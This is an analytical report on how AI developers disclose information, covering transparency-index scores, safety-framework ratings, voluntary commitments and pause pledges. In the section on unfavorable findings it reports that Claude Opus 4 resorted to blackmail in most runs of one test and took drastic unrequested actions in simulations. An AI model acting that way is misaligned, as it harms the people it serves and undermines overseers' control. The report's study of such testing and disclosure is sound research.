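| Amazon | How it versions its models | Version labels, with notice and time for customers to switch | No public protocol, only a life-cycle stage for each model |
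| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | Model weights | Open | Closed |

OpenAI, Meta and AI21 Labs each disclosed less on some topics than they had before. In 2024, OpenAI's answer about how it enforces its usage policies described human reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans. In 2025, the system card for o3 had much less on the subject. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful content that Llama 2 should not produce, but published no such list for Llama 4. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training.

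Stricter scoring cannot explain these losses, because the companies stopped disclosing the information. Wan and colleagues give examples but no count, so it is unclear how common such losses were. The examples also vary in seriousness. Mistral's flagship in 2024 was a model whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone could download. Its 2025 flagship was closed, so the loss reflects a change in how the company releases models. Meta dropped one figure about its hardware but supplied another.

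Wan and colleagues link the losses to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. This fits Verrecchia's account of proprietary cost better than it fits legitimacy theory, since public attention to AI companies was not falling in those years.

Scores may rise in future editions because the law requires disclosure, and neither theory is needed to explain such increases. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties for breaking the law's rules on these models began to apply in August 2026. The team matched its 2025 indicators to the official summary template and expects scores to rise as a result.

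### Business customers and other group differences

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Amazon does too by the team's definition, which covers companies that let developers connect to their main model but have no consumer app in Google's app store. These four average 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two that the team classes as consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5.

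Wan and colleagues suggest that the reason is that business customers demand information that someone choosing a chatbot has less use for. IBM advertises its Granite models to businesses as AI they can trust.

But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. All four business-facing companies that the team scored had volunteered to write reports. Apple, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and several others declined, and the team did not score them. One of them said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, which is the opposite of what one would expect from this explanation. The business-facing average might be much lower if the team had also scored reluctant companies. Amazon's score of 39 also shows that selling to businesses does not guarantee a high score.

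A lower proprietary cost could explain the same pattern. IBM told the team that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer said its model cost $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most. IBM and Writer may give away less of value by describing how they built a small model than OpenAI or Google would by describing one of theirs. IBM could then finish first because its customers want documents, because its secrets are worth less, or because its staff wrote excellent answers. Any of these could be true without IBM being more careful about risk than the companies below it.

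Developers that release their models' weights average 50, compared with 35 for those that don't. This difference comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average about 80. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also release their weights but average only 30, so open weights poorly predict whether a company is open about anything else.

Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, fully or in part, scored an average of 11 points higher than those that had not. The code came out midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues doubt that it affected the results. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

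### The effect of writing the report

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Much of this gap probably comes from information that outsiders could not have found. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point.

The team may also have missed public information. On average, the AI agent found more relevant material than the human researchers on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found more on 8. The team combined the results before scoring, but since each search missed so much, both could have missed some of the same facts.

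Companies that decline to write reports may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators they could score without a company's help, because each depends on something inherently public, such as released code, a change log or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, so the first group appears somewhat more open even where writing a report should make no difference.

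IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for most of the overall gap between companies that wrote their own reports and those that did not. The other four companies that wrote their own (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) average 36.5, 11.5 points more than the companies that did not. That difference is close to the average gain from replying to provisional scores.

Changes in a company's score are better evidence, because lasting differences between companies don't affect them. In 2024, when companies first wrote their own reports, AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 and Amazon's from 12 to 41. About half of the points AI21 Labs earned that year came from information it was disclosing for the first time. The new information was real, but the company could have published it earlier and apparently released it only because someone asked.

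Of the six companies that did not write reports in 2025, only Anthropic and DeepSeek engaged with the team after receiving their provisional scores. The other four, Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, ranked in the bottom four places. They may have stayed silent because they had little to add, but the ranking cannot distinguish a company that keeps information secret from one that does not reply.

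Anthropic's score of 46 is by far the highest among the six companies whose reports the team wrote. It might have been higher if Anthropic had written its own report, but only to a limited extent, because the company withheld the information for 27 indicators as proprietary.

### Why Frontier Model Forum members score in the middle

The team scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft, another member, declined to take part. The five received scores between 31 and 46, while the other eight companies ranged from 14 to 95.

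Wan and colleagues describe the members as holding fourth to eighth place, the exact middle of the ranking, but on the final scores DeepSeek is eighth and Meta ninth. The bunching is still unusual, since five companies placed at random among 13 would land within six neighboring places only about 3% of the time. But the team also compared companies in several other ways, and with enough comparisons, one is likely to show a pattern by chance.

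Wan and colleagues' explanation is that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. They also considered whether the forum coordinates what its members disclose, but know of no evidence that it does.

Their explanation is close to the bunching that legitimacy theory predicts. A company could aim for a respectable total, because it sees its provisional score and can add information before publication. But the replies show little sign that companies did this. AI21 Labs gained the most, although it already had about 47 points, more than any forum member's final score. xAI, a well-known company, left its score at 14.

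Legitimacy theory also predicts that companies under the most pressure will disclose the most. Meta and OpenAI have huge consumer audiences and receive a great deal of public criticism, yet they have the lowest scores of the five and lost the most points after 2024. The theory may still be right, because the public may care about things other than who supplies a company's chips, and these companies may seek approval through documents that the index barely counts. If so, the index is a poor test of the theory.

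The simplest version of signaling theory fits no better, because none of the companies best known for safety research is at the top. Adding proprietary cost improves the fit. Forum members score considerably lower than other companies on upstream indicators, where disclosure would help competitors most, and slightly higher on downstream ones, many of which a company can satisfy by publishing a policy. A large developer would then finish near the middle whether or not it was careful, which explains the cluster but also means that we can't judge a company's care from its place there.

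The order within the cluster is slightly more favorable to signaling theory. Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety among the five, comes first. It earned 33 of the 35 points that OpenAI earned, plus 13 that OpenAI did not. It missed the other two because it did not publish the terms of its program for paying people who find flaws, and its policy on deleting users' data did not explain how deletions affect training. Still, the 11-point gap is only slightly more than the average company gained by replying to the team, and the comparison covers only two companies.

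The five also reached their similar totals in different ways. Meta got the same result as each of the other four on fewer than 70 of the 100 indicators, while Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85 and Amazon and Google on 82. Two companies with about 40 points each would match on roughly 52 if their choices of what to publish were unrelated. Meta released its model's weights and the size of its training data, which the others kept secret, and published less than they did about risks and safeguards. If the public expected a particular set of facts from large AI developers, the five should have published much the same ones.

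## Hard facts and stated intentions in what developers publish

The 2025 index shows that Anthropic and OpenAI, two safety-focused companies, publish more hard evidence about risk than most developers but almost nothing about the data and computing power behind their models. Every developer except IBM scores higher on policies than on any other subject, and policies are mostly soft disclosure, meaning statements of intent rather than facts.

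### Which companies are safety-focused

It would be circular to identify safety-focused companies by how much they disclose about safety. A company's founding mission, its spending on safety research and its outside reputation are possible alternatives, but each has a weakness.

Anthropic has the clearest mission, calling itself an AI safety and research company in an announcement that Stanford CRFM quotes. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. But a mission statement is soft disclosure, and a company may keep it after its leaders or incentives change.

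Spending would be better evidence because it is costly, but outsiders can rarely see it. Developers earn a point in the index for disclosing how they divide computing power among their teams, and the sample answer gives 15% to safety. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek earned the point. Anthropic called the information proprietary, and OpenAI did not disclose it. A ranking by spending would therefore have to leave out the companies that matter most here.

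Researchers form their opinions of companies partly by reading what those companies publish. A company can therefore gain a reputation for safety by disclosing more, much as firms with poor environmental records apparently improved their reputations in the study of *Newsweek*'s green ranking.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-focused developer, judging by its mission and reputation. OpenAI and Google also do a great deal of safety research, but the case for calling them safety-focused is weaker. With so few companies, the scores can show a pattern but not establish a general rule.

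### Scores on inputs, risks and policies

Nine of the index's 18 subject areas fit into three groups:

- Facts about inputs: how the developer acquired its data, the properties of the data, computing power, and basic information about the model (30 indicators).
- Evidence on risk: risks and the safeguards built into the model (10 indicators).
- Policies: how the model should behave, what users may do with it, and safeguards in the products that use it (14 indicators).

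The table gives each company's average percentage score across the areas in each group, calculated from the area scores that Wan and colleagues published. Each area has equal weight.

| Company | Inputs | Evidence on risk | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Writer | 68 | 40 | 77 |
| AI21 Labs | 47 | 60 | 93 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 70 | 100 |
| Google | 11 | 30 | 85 |
| Amazon | 7 | 50 | 85 |
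| OpenAI | 2 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 20 | 45 |
| Meta | 38 | 10 | 65 |
| Alibaba | 31 | 0 | 50 |
| Mistral | 0 | 10 | 47 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 58 |
| Average | 28 | 35 | 71 |

Anthropic has the highest policy score of the 13 developers and ties with OpenAI for second on risk, at twice the average. On inputs, it scores less than half the average. Some of these percentages are based on very few points. For instance, if all 30 input indicators counted equally, Google would move ahead of Anthropic, by 5 points to 4.

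Meta scores 10 of the 30 points on inputs but only 1 of the 10 on risk, the opposite pattern from Anthropic and OpenAI. This probably reflects how Meta releases its models more than how careful it is. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see its size and structure, so a developer that releases them has little reason to keep those facts secret. The five developers with open weights average 80% on basic model information, compared with 12.5% for the other eight.

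xAI earned one input point, for naming the supplier of its computing power, and none on risk. It still earned 8 of the 14 policy points. A company can evidently get more than half the available credit for policies while publishing almost no evidence about its model.

The results on risk partly support signaling theory, since Anthropic and OpenAI score well above Google, Meta and xAI. But IBM scores higher still, and AI21 Labs is only 10 points behind, although neither is known mainly for safety research. Google is known for that research but scores below the average.

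### Hard and soft points within each group

Most of the input indicators require a hard fact, such as a quantity, a named source or a type of computer chip. Anthropic earned its four points for some of the softer disclosures, none of which is a quantity. Stanford CRFM gave it credit for listing its general methods of acquiring data, naming its web crawler, explaining how it notifies users about training on their data, and stating that Claude does not derive from another model. Website owners can look for the crawler in their logs, but outsiders have no good way to check the statement about Claude's origins. OpenAI's only input point was also for naming its crawler.

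Six of the ten risk indicators are hard. They cover the results of risk tests, the code and prompts needed to repeat them, which outsiders tested the model before release and on what terms, the parties contracted to evaluate risk, the results of tests with and without safeguards, and the code and prompts needed to repeat those. The other four are softer: a list of risks, a list of safeguards, an explanation of which safeguard addresses which risk, and a description of how the company prevents theft of its model.

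IBM earned five of the six hard points. Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each, AI21 Labs two, and Amazon and Writer one each. The other seven companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, earned none. All three of Google's points on risk came from the softer indicators. Google may still have run risk tests, because a company earns the point for results only if it publishes them at the same time as the model.

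A developer can satisfy most of the 14 policy indicators with a statement of its intentions or practices. Anthropic earned one point for saying that it wants Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and another for acknowledging that it does not watermark text. Three indicators require more concrete disclosures: the full text of a chatbot's standing instructions, access to the model's reasoning or a summary of it, and enforcement statistics. Anthropic earned the point for enforcement statistics by reporting 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 successful appeals.

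Anthropic earned 25 points in the three groups, about eight of them for hard information. By that count it publishes more narrative than fact, but the count depends heavily on how the index team divided up the subjects. Anthropic earned its single point for risk test results with more than 30 results, covering biological weapons, hacking, sabotage and other dangers. IBM earned the same point with seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for problems such as deception, violence and leaking personal information. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although the index assessed Granite 3.3. IBM's higher mark on risk therefore does not mean that it published more evidence about severe dangers than Anthropic did.

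The scoring rules sometimes favor a statement about disclosure over disclosure itself. Anthropic publishes reports on real cases of misuse, but it got no point for reporting misuse because it has no stated policy on when it will publish them. It got the point for reporting security incidents, although it told the team that it makes no commitment to disclose them.

Similarly, Anthropic named Apollo Research, Deloitte and the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies among those that tested its model before release. OpenAI named the same government bodies and three outside groups. Both developers scored 0 because they did not disclose the terms of the work. Under the same rule, a developer can earn the point by stating that no outsider tested its model before release.

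### What even the leaders leave out

Twelve of the 13 companies publish results on what their models can do, but only four published results on risk at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. A good capability score helps to sell the model, while a published risk may help someone sue the company. If so, even companies that measure both will tend to publish only their capability results.

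Evidence that safeguards work is also scarce. Eight companies list the safeguards they add in the last phase of training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI report what effect those safeguards have. Anthropic reran its biology prompts on Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, which blocked every harmful response. OpenAI reported that its monitor for dangerous biology conversations caught 98.7% of cases in a simulation and missed four, which implies a test set of about 300.

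These are hard facts by most standards, but they have gaps. Anthropic said it prioritized biological risks and so did not run its own specific tests for chemical risks, though it had some safeguards against the latter. OpenAI showed the combined effect of several safeguards but did not measure two of its main training methods separately. A reader of either system card cannot tell how much each part contributes.

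Only IBM published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for its tests of safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI use some public tests but keep others private. OpenAI has released software for running evaluations, but it does not seem to cover the company's simulated attacks on computer networks.

No company reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure capabilities. A model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers, which would make its score a poor guide to how well it solves new problems. Publishing more tests could make this worse, because they could end up in training data. Anthropic gives this as one reason for not publishing its tests, and also says that some of them contain dangerous information.

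That is a reasonable objection to publishing every question, but a company could still give independent researchers the tests under a confidentiality agreement, or report the overlap for the public tests it already uses.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic told the index team that its information on 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Twenty of these belong to the inputs group. The others concern how it processes data, its code, its plans for future models, the model's cost and weights, and the numerical precision at which it runs its models. None concerns risks, safeguards or policies.

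This is the pattern one would expect if proprietary cost were the main reason for the silence.

Anthropic also called its energy use, water use, and carbon emissions proprietary. This has some justification, because these figures can reveal how much computing power a company used. The index's sample answers start with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, convert them into about 10,000 megawatt-hours of energy, and then estimate water use at 20 million liters. A competitor that saw only the water figure could work backward to about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations. In practice the estimate would be rougher, because data centers differ in how efficiently they use energy and water.

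Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 30 indicators, and it sometimes gave a reason specific to the subject:

| Subject | Google's reason for not disclosing |
|---|---|
| Training data | Attackers could plant harmful material in it |
| Computing power and model structure | Competitors could learn trade secrets, and others could reverse-engineer the model |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard method of reporting it |
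| Total cost | The figure is highly confidential |
| Distribution and effects on users | Some aspects are hard to measure |

Google said that it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method of measuring computing power but will not publish the result. It argued that the number could reveal its approach when combined with other facts about the model. Because each disclosure might be harmless alone, the argument is hard to test one indicator at a time.

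Some reasons are about relevance. Anthropic said that naming the sources of its licensed data would not necessarily make its development more responsible, and it questioned what a list of its customers' products had to do with AI safety. These are fair criticisms of using the index as a measure of care, but they conveniently leave out the people who own the data or use the products, who may want the information for reasons other than safety.

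Other reasons concern security. Anthropic declined to publish its organization chart because this could put employees who work on sensitive parts of the model at risk. It also argued that publicizing security incidents would show attackers its weak points and make its security staff spend time responding to worried customers. Anthropic cannot publish detailed results of the US National Nuclear Security Administration's tests of Claude for nuclear risks, because the agency gives the company only general results and guidance to protect sensitive information.

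Wan and colleagues are skeptical of broad appeals to security. Anthropic and Google both described how they protect their models from theft, a subject on which one might expect them to be especially cautious. If they can do that safely, they can probably say more about other subjects.

OpenAI gave no reason for withholding most of the information it left out. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish information on 33 indicators. An explanation is more useful than silence because it can show that the company has the information, but outsiders usually cannot check whether the stated reason is the real one. Concern about copyright is a likely unstated reason. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company facing such claims could truthfully call its data sources proprietary and still be mainly worried about lawsuits.

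### System cards and reports after release

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their hardest facts in their system cards. Even there, a result may come with too little detail for an outsider to interpret it. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 problems in a public test of hacking ability. Readers who do not know how well skilled people perform on the same problems will learn little from this about how dangerous the model is.

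STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they scored it, how they tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and how people did on comparable tasks. A developer could meet most of these criteria without publishing the dangerous questions. The standard is also a better basis for judging system cards than their length or number of results.

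Outside evaluators add credibility to a system card, but the developer may control what appears in it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator and has the final say over the content. Evaluators can publish freely on tests of the released model, but for work done before release they are bound by a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval. Readers therefore cannot assume that an evaluator's full report was as favorable as the published excerpt.

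A report's format also affects how hard its disclosures are. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a questionnaire for developers of advanced AI. The first question is how the company defines and classifies risks, and OpenAI replied by describing the categories and scorecard in its safety framework. That is soft disclosure, but it is what the question called for. OpenAI's system card for o3 gives measured results on many of these risks.

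Legal requirements can make companies disclose facts they would not volunteer, though sometimes only vaguely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* states that the model's training data included between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video, one of only three ranges the form offered. This answer would not earn a point on Stanford's index, which requires a figure accurate to one significant digit. OpenAI still disclosed more here than it did for o3, when it told the index team nothing about the amount of data behind the model.

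System cards are published when a model is released, so they cannot report what happens once millions of people use it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, examined this later stage in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports covering 13 organizations, and rated the progress of the leading organizations and of the rest of the field on four practices.

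| Practice | Leading organizations | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited or moderate (the summary gives both) |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

According to Partnership on AI, the public has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Companies report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the extent of other kinds of misuse is unknown. They have published findings on risks to entry-level workers, but no research on the possible abuse of the workers they rely on to build AI. They also seek feedback on security problems more than on broader safety concerns.

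This resembles the selective disclosure that researchers found in environmental reports. Usage figures are hard information, and they can also make a product look popular and useful. Harm figures are less flattering and often harder to collect, and either reason could plausibly explain the pattern. The gap between the leaders and the rest suggests that many companies could collect more than they do.

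Anthropic's disclosures illustrate the leaders' strengths and limits. It has published usage figures by country and an analysis of one million conversations with Claude. It earned three of the five points for usage data, while Google and Meta earned none. But no company in the index gave detailed figures on the total use of its flagship model. Without a total, readers cannot calculate a rate of misuse from Anthropic's 690,000 banned accounts, or tell whether more bans next year would mean more abuse or better detection.

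Partnership on AI also warns that companies and recent laws increasingly favor sharing information privately. Regulators may learn more as a result, but a company that tells a government testing body everything and publishes nothing will get the same public disclosure score as one that tells nobody anything.

### Publishing unfavorable findings

Some companies also publish results that make their models look bad. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of the runs of one test. In 414 simulated conversations, an automated check found 58 cases in which the model took surprising and drastic action without being directly asked to. The three other Claude models in the comparison each had between 36 and 45. Anthropic also admitted that it had accidentally left out a training dataset that would have helped the model resist harmful instructions.

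In passages that Stanford CRFM quotes, Anthropic said that the missing data was probably not the only cause, and that reducing the problem took several kinds of changes. It also said that its ordinary training had done little to penalize one unwanted behavior, and that it added specific safeguards only very late in training.

Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about one awkward subject, how its models affect users' mental health after release. No indicator covers that subject, so OpenAI earned no points for these disclosures.

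Under signaling theory, such findings might be costly signals, because publishing them can worry customers, give critics material and attract regulators' attention. A company also has to look for a problem before it can report one. Anthropic had to run the blackmail test and check hundreds of simulated conversations, and a careless company might never have noticed the behavior.

However, candor also builds a reputation. Suppose that publishing a bad result loses a company 3 units of trust, but being seen as honest gains it 5. Any company with such a result would then publish it, whether or not it was careful. Publication would distinguish careful companies only if careless ones had more to lose, perhaps because their results were worse or because they had no remedy to announce. If careless companies lost 8 units instead of 3, they would stay silent.

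Legitimacy theory can explain the same behavior. A company that expects employees or outside researchers to reveal a problem may prefer to describe it first, in its own words. The company also chooses which bad results to publish. Outsiders do not know how many it has withheld, so a few published examples cannot show that it is candid in general.

The findings are better evidence about the models than about how careful the companies are. Anthropic has little reason to invent evidence that its model resorts to blackmail, so readers can take the result seriously even if the company published it to improve its image. But the result doesn't show that Anthropic is more careful than a competitor that published nothing, because the competitor may have found no such problem, never looked for one, or kept quiet about one it found.

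Publishing a bad result also hurts a company less if it has a remedy. Anthropic could describe what it had done about the missing training data, which probably made the mistake easier to admit. Reporting a fault that it could neither explain nor fix would hurt a company more, and so would be a stronger signal. Promising before testing to publish the results, whatever they were, would be stronger still, because the company could no longer choose which bad news to release.

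## Ratings of safety frameworks and of promises kept

Safety frameworks are developers' promises about how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if the results are bad. Twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Another six companies, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), made the same promise but had not kept it when SaferAI counted.

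A new safety framework is mostly soft disclosure, because nobody can yet check its promises about the future. Over time, outsiders can check it more easily by comparing the company's conduct with what it wrote. Some researchers therefore rate the wording of the promises, while others look for public evidence that companies kept them.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated all twelve frameworks for SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, which adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally:

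- Risk identification: how the company finds risks and works out how they could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurable thresholds trigger action.
- Risk treatment: its security, its safeguards, and how it checks that they still work.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that doesn't mention the subject gets 0, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

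One criterion is whether the company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50%. It gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no limit for the risk of losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

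The weights determine how much each answer affects the overall score. Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduces some of SaferAI's scores and weights from that year. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50% for covering the risks known from research, and 10% for explaining why they left some out. These two criteria count equally, so both companies got 30% for classifying known risks. This classification makes up 40% of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so it added 3 points to each company's overall score.

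OpenAI would have gained 4.5 points overall if it had explained its omissions perfectly. It was 2 points behind Anthropic in July 2025, so a few paragraphs of good explanation could have put it in first place without making any model safer.

Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual judgments. It also discloses that it helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third in the ratings, write its framework.

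### Results since 2024

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, ranked xAI last, as Chow (2024) reported in *Time*. They drew on everything the companies had published, including system cards and research papers. The second edition, in July 2025, covered only the companies' safety frameworks, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes. SaferAI narrowed the scope partly because large companies publish more and partly because a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in the second edition than in the first, but the method changed so much that their lower scores are poor evidence that either became less careful.

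The table gives the July 2025 scores and those in the December 2025 paper, all in percent.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35 | 34 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 33 | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 |
| G42 | – | 24 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Meta | 22 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 20 | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
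| Microsoft | – | 18 | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| Amazon | – | 18 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 18 | 16 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | – | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Naver | – | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | – | 8 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Median | – | 18 | 20 | 21 | 17 | 16 |

According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. By then Anthropic and Meta had replaced the frameworks that the December paper rated.

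The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard, based on industries that have managed danger for decades. But companies could promise much more than they do without writing anything new. A company that copied the best existing wording on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%.

Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but if risk treatment counted twice as much as each of the other dimensions, Google DeepMind would lead by about a point.

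The frameworks contain few numbers that an outsider could check. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it has the final say over the excerpts it publishes from evaluators' work.

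Smaller developers made some of the firmest promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. G42 promised annual external audits. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test its models every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may feel less pressure to keep their promises. A company that never expects to build a dangerous model gives up almost nothing by promising to stop building one, so under signaling theory the promise is weak evidence of how careful the company is.

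### Promises that differ from practice

A company's safety work can be better than its written policies, as Google's is. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google does some good safety research but scores low because its policies contain few solid commitments. For example, its framework says that the company's arguments for a model's safety "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a broader scorecard that also counts research and system cards, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

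xAI went wrong in the opposite direction. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card. A draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. It also weakened other promises. In February xAI had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and in August it said that it "may" do so. SaferAI lowered several of xAI's scores for the changes in wording, but xAI still tied for the top score on reporting risks to the public.

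SaferAI acknowledges that it takes frameworks at face value, so it may underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. It also checks only whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can therefore score well for having thresholds even if they are too high to catch anything.

In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge scored companies' safety policies in what it called a rapid review, and invited criticism of its method. It gave Amazon 58%, praising the physical security of its data centers but deducting points for omitting risk management and system cards. SaferAI later gave Amazon 18% overall but 74% for security measures, the highest of the twelve companies. Both groups saw security as Amazon's strength, so the 40-point gap probably comes more from the standards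 and documents they used than from any decline at Amazon.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, examined whether the 16 companies had published evidence of keeping their commitments. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing by outsiders, watermarking and the security of model weights. Wang's team divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording directly from the commitments.

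The team collected evidence up to the end of 2024 and counted only what the companies had published, leaving out leaks and press reports. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The weakest subject was the security of model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its developer's safeguards. Its three indicators cover cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. The companies averaged 17%, or 8 of 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned all eight, and the other 11 companies, including Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero.

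A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company had kept the commitment. It does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights as promised without publishing anything about it. It might also have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of how it detects insider threats could help an insider avoid detection.

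Some companies may have had little to protect. Several signatories mostly do not develop models, and Wang and colleagues consider the commitment to protect model weights inappropriate for them. The July 2023 promises covered only future models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. The eight companies that signed in September agreed to cover models more powerful than the best they had produced. A company that never released a model above its threshold could not have broken its promise, even if it scored poorly.

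High scores also have limited value as evidence. Some indicators repeat vague language from the commitments, such as whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams or takes steps to protect children. A company can probably satisfy these by describing what it already does. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because it does not establish what they would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months what steps they took for each commitment, which would make such changes easier to see.

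The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six Frontier Model Forum members that had signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The members that Stanford's transparency index also scored were in the middle of that index, but the White House indicators mostly cover safety work and include very little on training data or computing power. Two of the 30 indicators concern a forum for sharing information, so membership probably helped. These companies were also among the first to sign, and were well known enough to expect the public to notice if they did nothing.

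Legitimacy theory fits that last point well, since a famous company that made a promise at the White House faces public pressure to show that it kept it. Signaling theory could explain the same result if the companies that published evidence had also done the most to keep their promises. The study measures what companies published, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Pledges to pause development

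The most demanding promise in the frameworks was to stop developing a model if the company could not make it safe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists conditions for halting development as a feature the policies share. The pledges were still not very firm in 2025, when SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for this criterion. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%.

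According to the Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute's panel includes prominent advocates who share its concerns about advanced AI, so the companies' own documents are a useful check on the claim.

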